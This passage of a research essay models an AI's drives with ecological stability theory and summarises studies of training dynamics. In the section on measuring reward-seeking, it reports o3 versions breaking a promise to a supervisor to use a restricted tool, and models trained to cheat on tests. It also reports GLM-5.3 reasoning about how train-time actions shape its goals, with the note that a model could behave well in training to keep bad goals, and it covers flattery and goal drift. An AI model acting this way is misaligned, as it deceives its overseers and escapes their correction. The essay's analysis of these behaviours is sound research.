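Simulations of a neural network matched the formula closely. The researchers also simulated pairs of Lotka–Volterra communities with the same changing interactions but different starting populations. In conditions where fixed interactions would have produced chaos, the two communities often converged on the same fluctuating course. Extinctions didn't cause this convergence, since more species survived when interactions changed.

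This helps an AI only if the changes are fast and don't depend on the drives themselves. Learning probably fails the second condition. If a strong drive tends to alter the interactions in ways that strengthen it further, the changes would accumulate instead of averaging out, and the model leaves out this kind of feedback.

### Complexity in real food webs

*No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* found that complex food webs were no less stable than simple ones. It covered 116 webs from seas, fresh water and land, each with 6 to 54 species or groups of species. Ecologists had already estimated the mass, diet and growth rate of every species, and the study used these estimates to calculate an interaction matrix for each web. The matrices left out self-limitation, so the largest real part of a matrix's eigenvalues measured how much self-limitation that web would need to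 be stable.

May's combined measure, σ√(nC), explained only 4% of the differences in stability between webs, and the number of species and the connectance explained almost none.

The researchers then shuffled the matrices 1,000 times for each web, keeping the number of species, the connectance and σ the same. They wanted to see which features of the real webs had to disappear before complexity made them less stable. In this table, the slope is the extra self-limitation required per unit of complexity.

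| Change to the webs | Slope | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.005 | 4% |
| moved strong predator–prey pairs to random places | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| shuffled who eats whom | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| broke the match between the two effects in a pair | 0.06 | 20% |
| replaced the real strengths with a bell curve | 0.24 | 65% |
| made everything random | 0.33 | 66% |

Most of the difference from random webs therefore comes from the pattern of many weak interactions and a few very strong ones. A few strong links can make σ large without making the web unstable, as long as they don't form loops that amplify a disturbance. In some of the webs, which the researchers examined closely, groups of two to five species were often responsible for the extreme eigenvalues. For an agent with a few dozen drives, examining the strongest links might be more informative than calculating σ.

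The study had no measurements of self-limitation, so it can't show whether any of the webs is stable. The underlying food-web models also assume that every species is in equilibrium, and nobody disturbed the real ecosystems to see whether they recovered.

Evidence from microbes seems at first to point the opposite way. In *Complexity–stability trade-off in empirical microbial ecosystems*, Yonatan, Amit and colleagues (2022) compared communities from different parts of the human body and from sea sponges in different places. Because mapping every interaction among hundreds of microbes isn't practical, they estimated an "effective connectance" for each community as a whole. The method recovered the true value accurately in simulations with random interactions. *Top-down analysis of the complexity of environmental and human-associated microbial ecosystems*, by Yonatan, Amit and Bashan, reports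 that real communities ranged from tens to hundreds of species and that the larger ones tended to have a lower effective connectance.

These results are compatible because the microbial study tested whether communities with more species have sparser interactions, while the food-web study tested whether more complex webs are less stable. The food webs show a similar trade-off, in that larger and better-connected webs tend to have weaker interactions (the correlation between σ and √(nC) is −0.64).

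May's criterion predicts a trade-off like this in systems that have lasted. Communities with many species and strong, dense interactions would have collapsed before anyone could sample them. If a developer has just added ten drives to an AI, its goal system has not been through a similar filter, unless training provides one. The stability of old ecosystems is therefore weak evidence that a newly enlarged goal system would be stable.

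### Bacteria past the limit

In work published in *Science* in 2022, Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues deliberately pushed bacterial communities past their limit, which surveys can't do. MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* describes how they assembled communities of 2 to 48 species and varied the strength of the interactions by changing the amount of food. Extra food lets populations grow larger and change their environment more, for instance by making it more acidic.

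With few species or weak interactions, all the species coexisted at steady levels. As the researchers increased the number of species or the strength of their interactions, some species disappeared and the rest remained steady. With further increases, the populations began to fluctuate persistently. Aparicio and Liu (2023), in *Distinct dynamic phases observed in bacterial microcosms*, stress that communities lose species before they lose stability, as the Lotka–Volterra equations predict.

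According to MIT News, in the theory behind the experiment only the strength of interactions matters, not whether species compete, cooperate or eat each other. The experiment is a weak test of that claim because most of the interactions were competitive. Allesina and Tang's results for different types of interaction suggest the claim is too broad.

In a follow-up study, *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) started 17 communities with 20 species each and plenty of food. Every day they diluted the cultures and added a trace of all the original species. After six days, between two and nine species survived in each community. Nine communities were steady and eight fluctuated, and the fluctuating ones contained about twice as many species as the steady ones.

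If drives behaved the same way, a developer who wanted a stable agent with many values, and who trained several copies and kept the steadiest, would tend to pick one that had lost more of its drives. The trace of every species added each day also matters, because it allowed species that had almost vanished to recover. An AI would have no such inflow unless its developer provided one, perhaps by regularly training it on situations that call for each drive.

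On the sixth day, the researchers added a new species to see whether it would establish itself. This is the experiments' closest analogue to adding a drive to an agent that already has many.

| Resident community | New species that established themselves |
|---|---|
| 20 species at the start, plenty of food, steady | 1 of 60 |
| 20 species at the start, plenty of food, fluctuating | 8 of 61 |
| 20 species at the start, little food | 56% |
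| 12 species at the start, little food | 85% |

Newcomers were therefore much less likely to succeed where interactions were strong, but they had larger effects when they did. A successful newcomer changed 53% of the list of surviving species where food was plentiful and 39% where it was scarce. Under strong interactions, newcomers also did worse than the original species had at the start, so the order of arrival mattered. By analogy, a drive that a developer adds late might not survive in an agent whose existing drives interact strongly, even if it would have survived had it been there from the start.

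*Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms* directly tested whether a community's final state depends on its starting mix of species. The experiment used about 100 bacterial communities, drawn from pools of 6, 12 or 24 species. The researchers usually started each community in eight ways, with a different species making up nearly all of the initial population each time, and kept the conditions identical for seven days. With few species and weak interactions, a community ended up in the same state however it began. With more species and stronger interactions, the same community could reach several steady states, or be steady from one start and fluctuate from another.

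Acidity was a simpler cause of some of the alternatives. Bacteria change the acidity around them, and acidity affects which bacteria thrive, so communities fell into an acidic group with little total growth and an alkaline group with much more. A shared condition like this can split a system into two states even without a complicated network. An assistant's available computing time might have a similar effect if some drives used it up and others grew stronger when it was scarce.

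### Small errors that accumulate

Even an agent well within the limit can spend most of its time away from its balance. The eigenvalue test shows whether an agent recovers from a single disturbance, but real agents face a constant stream of small ones. Under steady random noise, the typical size of a pattern of deviation is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the rate at which the pattern fades. In the earlier agent with 24 drives, the slowest pattern fades at a rate of 0.13, compared with 1 for an isolated drive, so the same noise makes that pattern about 2.7 times as large as the isolated drive's deviation.

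The strength of the noise affects how far the drives wander but not whether they are stable. In *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?*, random pushes from outside change the size of the fluctuations but not the stability limit. Two agents can therefore have the same eigenvalues even if one behaves much more erratically than the other.

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found a practical example in groups of language models. The models had to update a small record (a number, a letter and a level from 1 to 9) through 12 steps with fixed rules. In a chain, one model carried out each step and passed the record to the next. In a star, four models proposed an update at every step and a judge combined their proposals. In a mesh, four models criticised one another's proposals and then voted. Every model was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open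 model from 2024, and each arrangement ran 100 times.

Before running the models, the researchers calculated how strongly each arrangement should amplify a disturbance, using the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes which models pass information to which. The chain scored 1, making it the most stable arrangement by this measure, while the star and the mesh both scored 10. Like the loop-free systems in Gardner's work, a chain has no feedback, because information passes through each model only once.

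The chain also made the largest errors. The error in the number, added up over the 12 steps, averaged 2,094 for the chain, 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

Parks and Alharthi explain this with a simple model of noise. Suppose each model makes a random error of typical size σ and the next model builds on the result. Nothing corrects the earlier errors, so after t steps the typical error is σ√t. If four models work on each step and their errors are independent, averaging their results halves the error. The chain's total error should then be twice that of the other arrangements. The measured ratios were about 1.7 and 1.8.

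The comparison isn't entirely fair because the chain used one model per step and the others used at least four. Extra attempts might have reduced the error under almost any arrangement, so the experiment doesn't establish that chains are inherently worse. But it does show that a system with a good eigenvalue score is still vulnerable to errors that enter at every step.

The chain did well against a single disturbance, the kind that stability analysis deals with. When the researchers changed the number by 15, the final value moved by an average of 238 in the chain, 247 in the mesh and 444 in the star. So the arrangement that best withstands a single disturbance can also be the worst at limiting accumulated error.

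Averaging also removes only errors that differ between models. If all four copies misread a rule in the same way, neither a judge nor a vote would correct the mistake. An AI's drives could have the same weakness if they all relied on one network's representation of the situation, because an error in that representation would cause errors in every drive.

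## Drives formed and changed by training

May filled his matrices at random, but neither ecosystems nor AIs form that way. Species arrive in a community one after another, and only some stay. An AI's drives also appear gradually, and training strengthens some and weakens others according to the reward they bring. If this process removes the drives that destabilise an agent, a trained agent could stay stable with more drives than May's criterion allows.

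### How a community assembles

Ecologists use the term *community assembly* for the process in which species arrive, establish themselves or fail, and sometimes displace others. In the simplest version, a few individuals of a new species reach a community that has already settled. Under the Lotka–Volterra equations, the newcomer grows at a rate, relative to its size, of

1 − (α₁N₁ + α₂N₂ + …)

where each N is a resident population's size and each α is how strongly it suppresses the newcomer. If the rate is positive, the newcomer spreads. The community then settles again, perhaps without some of its former members, until the next species arrives.

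The same calculation applies to drives by analogy. The earlier pair of curiosity and thrift settled at strengths of 0.83 and 0.33. Suppose a drive for thoroughness is added, with suppression coefficients of 0.6 from curiosity and 0.9 from thrift. Its initial growth rate is 1 − (0.6 × 0.83) − (0.9 × 0.33), or about 0.2, so it becomes established. If the coefficient from curiosity were 0.9 instead, the rate would be about −0.05 and the new drive would die out.

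Whether the existing drives persist depends on how the new drive, thoroughness, affects them. If thoroughness suppresses curiosity by 0.3 and thrift by 0.6, all three drives persist, though thrift falls to 0.07. If it suppresses thrift by 0.7 instead, thrift disappears and the agent has two drives, as it did before the addition, with curiosity settling at 0.85 and thoroughness at 0.49. Thrift's growth rate is then −0.02, so it can't return.

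The interactions that survive assembly are a biased sample of those in the whole pool of species. Suppose pairs of species suppress each other with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. Both species survive only if both strengths are below 1, which is true of a quarter of the pairs. The average suppression is 0.5 in those pairs, compared with 1 across all pairs. An assembled community can therefore be larger than May's criterion would suggest if σ were calculated from the whole pool.

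The filter removes species that can't last, but a community that fluctuates forever can still pass it. It also doesn't protect a community against kinds of newcomers that have never arrived before. Species from the pool keep establishing themselves until none of the remaining ones can grow, so a fully assembled community has no room for them.

### Reward as the filter

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes whatever produced the high scores more likely. A drive that leads to high scores should strengthen, much as a species with a positive growth rate grows in number.

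New drives enter an AI's goal system less easily than new species enter an ecosystem, because training can't reward a drive that never influences an attempt. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward can evaluate. The range of possible drives therefore depends heavily on what the model learned before reinforcement learning began.

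A small model shows when one drive displaces another. Suppose curiosity steers a share p of an agent's attempts and caution steers the rest. Each drive grows in proportion to the reward it earns compared with the average, which gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(reward for curiosity − reward for caution)

The outcome depends on how each drive's reward changes as it becomes more common:

| Reward for curiosity | Reward for caution | Outcome |
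|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | curiosity displaces caution |
| 1 − p | 0.8 − (1 − p) | both persist, at 60% and 40% |
| p | 1 − p | whichever starts ahead displaces the other |

If curiosity earns a fixed reward of 0.6 and caution earns 0.5, the ratio of curiosity to caution grows as e^(0.1t). If the drives start equal, curiosity steers 73% of attempts after 10 units of training and 99% after 46. With a smaller advantage, curiosity would still come to dominate, but later.

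Both drives persist when each earns less reward as it becomes more common. For example, exploring might lose value once the agent has made the easy discoveries, and checking might once few mistakes remain. At shares of 60% and 40%, both drives earn 0.4. If caution nearly disappeared, it would earn about 0.8 per attempt while curiosity earned almost nothing, so caution would recover. In general, both drives persist if each earns more than the other when it is rare, which is the same condition a newcomer must meet in community assembly.

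If each drive earns more reward with practice, an even split of attempts between drives is unstable. An agent that starts with 55% of its attempts under curiosity reaches 95% after about six units of training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer" and uses them to study how much a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result.

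Rare drives can also recover more slowly than this equation suggests. In a simple policy-gradient learner, the rate of change contains an extra factor of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the drives are equal and about 0.01 when one has fallen to 1%. If both learners change at the same rate when the drives are equal, a drive at 1% recovers about 25 times more slowly under the policy gradient. A drive could therefore pass the test for persistence and still be nearly absent when training ends.

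Developers can preserve a losing drive by penalising departures from the model's original behaviour. If the weight of the penalty is β and the drives start equal, the ratio of curiosity to caution settles at e^(difference in reward/β). If curiosity earns a reward of 0.6 and caution earns 0.5, a β of 0.1 leaves caution with 27% of attempts, while a β of 0.01 leaves it with fewer than one in 20,000. The penalty limits every drive's growth, so it works much like self-limitation.

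### Sixty runs from one starting point

A toy experiment shows how far apart training runs can end when the agent influences its own reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times with the prompts in the same order, using two wordings of the request for a reward.

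All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models described feelings in a human-like way, one professed loyalty to the Party, and another rewarded itself for announcing that its answer deserved full marks. Many of the trained models claimed to have feelings, which the original model always denied. However, some of those models answered yes to almost any question.

This resembles the case in which the drive that starts out strongest comes to dominate, since a habit that leads a model to rate itself highly gets reinforced. Small early differences could then lead to different stable states. But Zhong did not measure the strength of any drive, and a model that can reward itself for anything is an extreme case. An outside grader would rule out many of these outcomes.

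### Traits that rise without earning anything

Training can strengthen a drive that doesn't cause success. In the small model above, the average level of any trait changes at a rate equal to its *covariance* with reward, a measure of how much the two vary together. This is a simple form of the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology.

Suppose an assistant attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 50. It makes an extra check in 30 of the successes and 20 of the failures. The covariance between checking and success is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05, so checking starts to rise by 5 percentage points per unit of training. This would happen even if checking made no difference and the assistant just checked more often on easy tasks.

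*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a simulation. The researchers rewarded actions only for their quality and added a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the Price equation reproduced these changes. They then tested the equation on small language models.

Training can link drives that don't otherwise affect each other. If caution usually appears alongside thoroughness, rewarding thoroughness strengthens caution too. If caution mostly appears on hard tasks that the agent fails, training could weaken it even though it was helping.

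A trait that is absent from every attempt, or present to the same degree in all of them, has zero covariance with reward, so reward can't directly strengthen or weaken it. Reward also doesn't select between two drives that always favor the same action during training, because both earn the same reward. Training can therefore keep many redundant drives without testing what each would do in situations where they favor different actions.

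### Why variety might favour fewer drives

Research on reinforcement learning suggests that varied training could reduce the variety of an AI's drives.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It defines measurable quantities for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models. Such measurements could help test a hypothesis from the essay *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

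A calculation shows how this could happen when total practice is fixed. Suppose an agent has 1,000 practice episodes to divide among its environments, and a drive with k relevant episodes succeeds in k/(k + 100) of its attempts. A local drive learns only from episodes in its own environment. A general drive learns from all 1,000 episodes but is only 70% as effective for the same amount of practice.

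| Environments | Success of each local drive | Success of the general drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 64% |
| 5 | 67% | 64% |
| 10 | 50% | 64% |
| 50 | 17% | 64% |

With six or more environments, the general drive does better in every environment and could displace all the local ones. If the agent instead had 1,000 episodes in each one, the local drives would stay at 91% and the general drive would never exceed 70%.

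*Physics of RL* supports its hypothesis with a more detailed toy model. In each attempt at an environment, the agent either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill. Each approach improves faster the more the agent uses it, and some of the improvement transfers to similar environments. With one environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts out more effective or improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments has an effect like faster learning, and it helps reward-seeking most when improvements in reasoning about reward transfer well. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

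The essay states that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by one approach doesn't help the other. One reader objected that reasoning about reward should take resources, and that an agent has no reason to do it if it adds nothing to its local skills. Another pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Curiosity or a habit of checking might also be useful almost everywhere.

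Reward-seeking has one advantage over drives such as curiosity, because a reward-seeking AI changes its behaviour to fit whatever the grader rewards. Curiosity may earn reward in a research task and lose it in a task with a deadline, so the losses partly cancel the gains. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. Varied training might therefore leave a group of similar drives, though this would still be a much narrower set than one drive for each kind of task.

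### Measuring reward-seeking

A drive to be honest and a drive to score highly produce the same behavior when the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two drives by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy is then more willing than the second to finish tasks at all costs, the model is sensitive to what it thinks the grader rewards. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

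They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
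|---|---|---|---|
| earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared in coding style, where the documents gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences about matters such as double quotes. Over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents gave opposite preferences to two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the gap changed comparatively little, so the increase was specific to the grader and not a general rise in obedience.

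The researchers also checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

If a model is honest only when it thinks the grader rewards honesty, its honesty comes from reward-seeking rather than from a separate drive. An agent could seem to have many drives, being careful in one setting and curious in another, when a single drive produces all of it. The later version of o3 fits this description fairly well in the promise test. But the experiment can't show whether the gap grew because reward-seeking strengthened, because an independent drive for honesty weakened, or both.

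According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reading either set of documents made the earlier version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The later version's 87% was close to its original rate, so the striking change was that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The trend may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a project one person did during a training course, on a different model, so it doesn't refute the result for o3. It does suggest that reinforcement learning need not make a model more of a reward-seeker, so an agent's other drives may survive some training runs and not others.

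### Can strong drives protect themselves?

Reward determines which drives grow, but drives also influence what the agent does, and so which experiences it learns from. In *Understanding and avoiding value drift* (2022), Alex Turner, one of the developers of shard theory, argued that strong drives can preserve themselves through this influence. Reinforcement strengthens the considerations that led to a reward. For example, a person who values honesty can turn down a job that pays for lying. They can also notice their motives for telling the truth, so that each success reinforces honesty instead of a wish for praise.

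Some models may already be aware enough of training to protect their goals from it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely later, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. In their examples, the goals the model was protecting seemed to agree with what its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals.

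Turner's argument is most convincing when one drive is already dominant. Herd replies that it doesn't show that a system with several goals would be stable. The small model helps show why. If curiosity and caution each steer the agent towards experiences that reinforce them, each is reinforced more as it becomes more common, and whichever starts ahead displaces the other. The self-protection that makes a single strong drive stable can therefore destabilise a balance between two. To preserve the balance, the agent would need something that protects the combination, such as the goals about its own goals that Goertzel describes.

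A drive may change in meaning even if it keeps its strength. Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly distinguished *motivation drift*, in which the agent's motives change, from *representation drift*, in which its understanding of what it is pursuing changes. An assistant whose caution fades after months of easy tasks shows motivation drift, while one that stays just as cautious but comes to think of a mistake as anything the grader marks wrong shows representation drift.

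An interaction matrix would directly capture only the first kind. All the drives could return quickly to their usual strengths after every disturbance while the agent's behavior gradually changed. Turner's self-protection might not help either, because a drive can't easily preserve its original meaning once the agent has stopped representing that meaning.

### Drift during a task

A language model's goals can also shift while its weights stay fixed. In *Technical Report* (2025), an early evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, Arike and colleagues found the strongest drift when an agent first pursued an instrumental goal and then had to return to its original one under pressure to do otherwise. Emphasising the original goal nearly eliminated drift in a simpler setting but wasn't enough after the agent had switched goals.

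The researchers tested three hypotheses to explain this, and two of their experiments helped separate the effect of distance from that of imitation. If the original instructions lost influence because they were far back in the text, any text in between should cause drift. But replacing the instrumental phase with one message that repeated a single token caused less drift. When the researchers kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences, drift was higher and matched how susceptible each agent had been in the original test. They concluded that drift came mostly from agents continuing a pattern in the preceding text, and less from distance.

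In another rich-get-richer process, each action a model takes becomes part of the text it reads next, which makes similar actions more likely. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected this kind of imitation in their runaway models. This feedback can happen within an hour, whereas training might take weeks to have a similar effect.

In Menon and colleagues' stock-market simulation, newer models mostly resisted direct pressure but often inherited drift. The researchers note that a drift-resistant agent isn't necessarily safer, because it may also resist legitimate correction. They also warn that an agent could mistake an instrumental goal for its main one, for example by treating a literature review as the purpose of a research project. A long task could therefore add a drive that nobody intended.

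### Written principles as added drives

Developers also add drives on purpose by writing a document that describes how a model should behave, which companies call a specification or constitution, and training the model to follow it. The document contains principles such as being honest, avoiding harm and respecting the user's choices. A principle isn't a drive until training gives it influence over what the model does.

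The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of principles. Ten principles form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. If 5% of pairs conflict in ways the document doesn't resolve, there are about 2 unresolved conflicts with ten principles and about 61 with fifty.

Zhang and colleagues searched for conflicts between principles in model specifications in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values and compared the answers of twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. They found principles that contradicted each other, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

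Models from different families also had systematically different priorities, despite similar training objectives. One explanation, from the later study *Mind the Gap* (2026), is that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers have to settle the matter themselves, in ways the written principles don't describe. The study also reports that Zhang and colleagues found disagreements even among models trained on the same specification.

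None of this shows that more principles make a model less consistent. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number of principles, and they chose scenarios that forced trade-offs, so their results are weak evidence of how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. They also compared models with each other, and a single model might still resolve every conflict the same way each time. A direct test would train copies of one model on specifications of different lengths and measure how consistently each copy behaved.

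These problems suggest that adding principles could make a goal system either more or less stable. Contradictions become more likely as principles accumulate, but rules that are too coarse need more detail. Suppose a specification asks a model to be honest and kind, and a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem. Adding a principle that honesty takes priority when someone asks for an assessment would resolve the conflict, while adding one that tells the model always to encourage creative work would make it worse.

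## Whether many drives protect against a badly specified one

Developers can't expect to specify every drive correctly. Suppose a developer wants helpful answers but measures helpfulness by how often users praise them. Praise is then a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and an answer can win praise without being helpful. An assistant with only that drive would learn to flatter. If it also had drives toward accuracy, thrift and caution, those might limit the damage.

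### The argument for a mixture

The psychologist Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, recommends building AIs with many independent, conflicting goals, as people have. People change goals when they reach one, when something blocks it, when a better opportunity appears, or when they tire of suppressing everything else. Muraven expects an AI built this way to escape obsessions. A mistake in one goal would also affect the whole system less, and no single misspecified goal could ruin everything. But the agent would be less efficient, more easily distracted and more likely to give up.

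Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, reach a similar conclusion from biology. Eating, drinking and mating are all proxies for evolutionary fitness. An animal that gets stuck on one of them does badly, as in addiction, but the proxies approximate fitness better when they are in balance. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues add that proxies need periods of separation to stay different from one another. They cite research in which groups solved problems better when members first worked alone and then combined their solutions. They recommend having many AI systems with different objectives, so applying their advice to the drives within one AI is an inference.

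In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) thinks it helps that an organism's values are inconsistent, because an extreme option that looks best by one criterion usually looks bad by another, so the organism is less likely to choose it. Heylighen finds only a "rudimentary analogue" of this in language models, which learned from texts that express many different values.

These arguments draw mainly on humans and other organisms, and none is supported by an experiment on an AI. Heylighen also points out that natural selection eliminates organisms whose values systematically mislead them. A newly assembled mixture of drives has not gone through that selection.

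For an AI's drives to protect against a bad one, several things have to be true:

- The drives make different mistakes.
- Other drives push against whatever the bad drive wants.
- Between them, the drives cover everything that matters and weigh it sensibly.
- The agent doesn't search so hard that it finds the options where the drives' mistakes are largest.
- No drive gains enough influence to overrule the rest.

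### Averaging out mistakes

The ecological counterpart is the meadow described earlier, where total growth stays steady while individual species fluctuate. In a grassland experiment at Cedar Creek, Minnesota, David Tilman and colleagues sowed plots with different numbers of prairie species. In 2006, after about a decade, they reported that total plant mass varied less from year to year in the more diverse plots, even though individual species varied more.

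Averaging can reduce the mistakes of drives in the same way. Suppose an agent judges each option by averaging the scores that n drives give it. Each score is the option's true worth plus an error with mean zero and variance v, and the errors of any two drives have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors includes n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the average error is

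[nv + n(n − 1)ρv] / n² = v(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

With ten drives, the variance falls to 0.10v if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.55v if ρ is 0.5. However many drives the agent has, the variance can't fall below ρv when ρ is positive, because averaging doesn't remove the error the drives share.

| Correlation between errors | Variance with 10 drives | Variance with 100 drives | Most independent drives that any number can equal |
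|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10v | 0.01v | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.19v | 0.11v | 10 |
| 0.39 | 0.45v | 0.40v | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.55v | 0.51v | 2 |

In the earlier example of sixteen species, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the fluctuation of the total from 5% to nearly 15%.

Negatively correlated errors cancel out even more than independent ones. At ρ = −0.1, the average error of ten drives has a variance of 0.01v. A developer could aim for this by pairing drives with opposite faults, such as one that overrates long answers and one that overrates short ones.

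The formula assumes that errors average to zero. If every drive overrates flattery by the same amount, the average overrates it by that amount too.

### How often AIs make the same mistakes

There are no known measurements of ρ for the drives inside one AI. The closest measurements come from separate language models acting as judges, and the results are discouraging.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from 2024 and 2025, spanning seven families, to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Over 1,000 pairs, each labeled by 100 people, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%, and more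 sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Drives inside one network probably have more in common than these judges, which came from different companies. The drives share training data and may all rely on the same representation of a situation. More capable models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

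Making the judges more different can lower the correlation between their errors without much reducing how often they accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation again fell.

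If two judges each accept a false claim 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both accept it 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept it 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while halving each judge's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. By analogy, a developer may gain more from repairing each drive than from making the drives more varied.

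### Drives that don't object

Averaging reduces a bad drive's contribution to the score, but this changes the agent's behaviour only if other drives depend on the same variable. Let x be the amount of flattery in an answer, and suppose a badly specified drive for praise adds 10x to the answer's score. If nine other drives each subtract ½x², the total is 10x − 4.5x², and the agent chooses x ≈ 1.1. With only one opposing drive, it chooses x = 10.

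If flattery doesn't affect the scores of the nine other drives, the agent flatters as much as it can. Cutting the weight of the praise drive to a tenth makes no difference, because more flattery still gives a higher total score. Fifty drives for things like speed, thrift and curiosity might therefore offer less protection against flattery than one drive for honesty.

Muraven's proposal also lets a bad drive act at full strength whenever its turn comes, because an agent that pursues one goal at a time doesn't average its drives at each step. Suppose the bad drive gets one turn in ten and does something irreversible on 1% of its turns. Over 1,000 turns across all drives, the chance of at least one irreversible act is 63%, and over 10,000 it is almost 100%. Taking turns can prevent harm that needs prolonged attention, such as an obsession that crowds out everything else, but it only delays an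 irreversible act that takes a single turn.

Muraven would allow some ethical rules to override all other goals, which would make those rules stronger than if they were averaged with the other goals. But the other goals could not then offset a mistake in such a rule. Muraven notes that an agent overtrained never to hurt people might find it impossible to give an injection.

### Leaving something out

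Sometimes the developer leaves out something that matters, so no drive protects it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case. In its model, people care about a set of attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so an agent that keeps increasing some attributes must eventually reduce others.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, with quality and diversity in between. The designers choose to include only revenue and quality in the agent's proxy. Suppose that these start at 1 each, and diversity and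 well-being start at 7 each:

| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| end | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent helps at first because revenue and quality are scarce. It then keeps optimizing and leaves people worse off than when it started, while its score rises throughout.

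Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum, because lowering a missing attribute always frees some resources for the attributes the agent does count. They also prove that the true value eventually falls below any given level if states far enough in any direction are either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on how the agent optimises.

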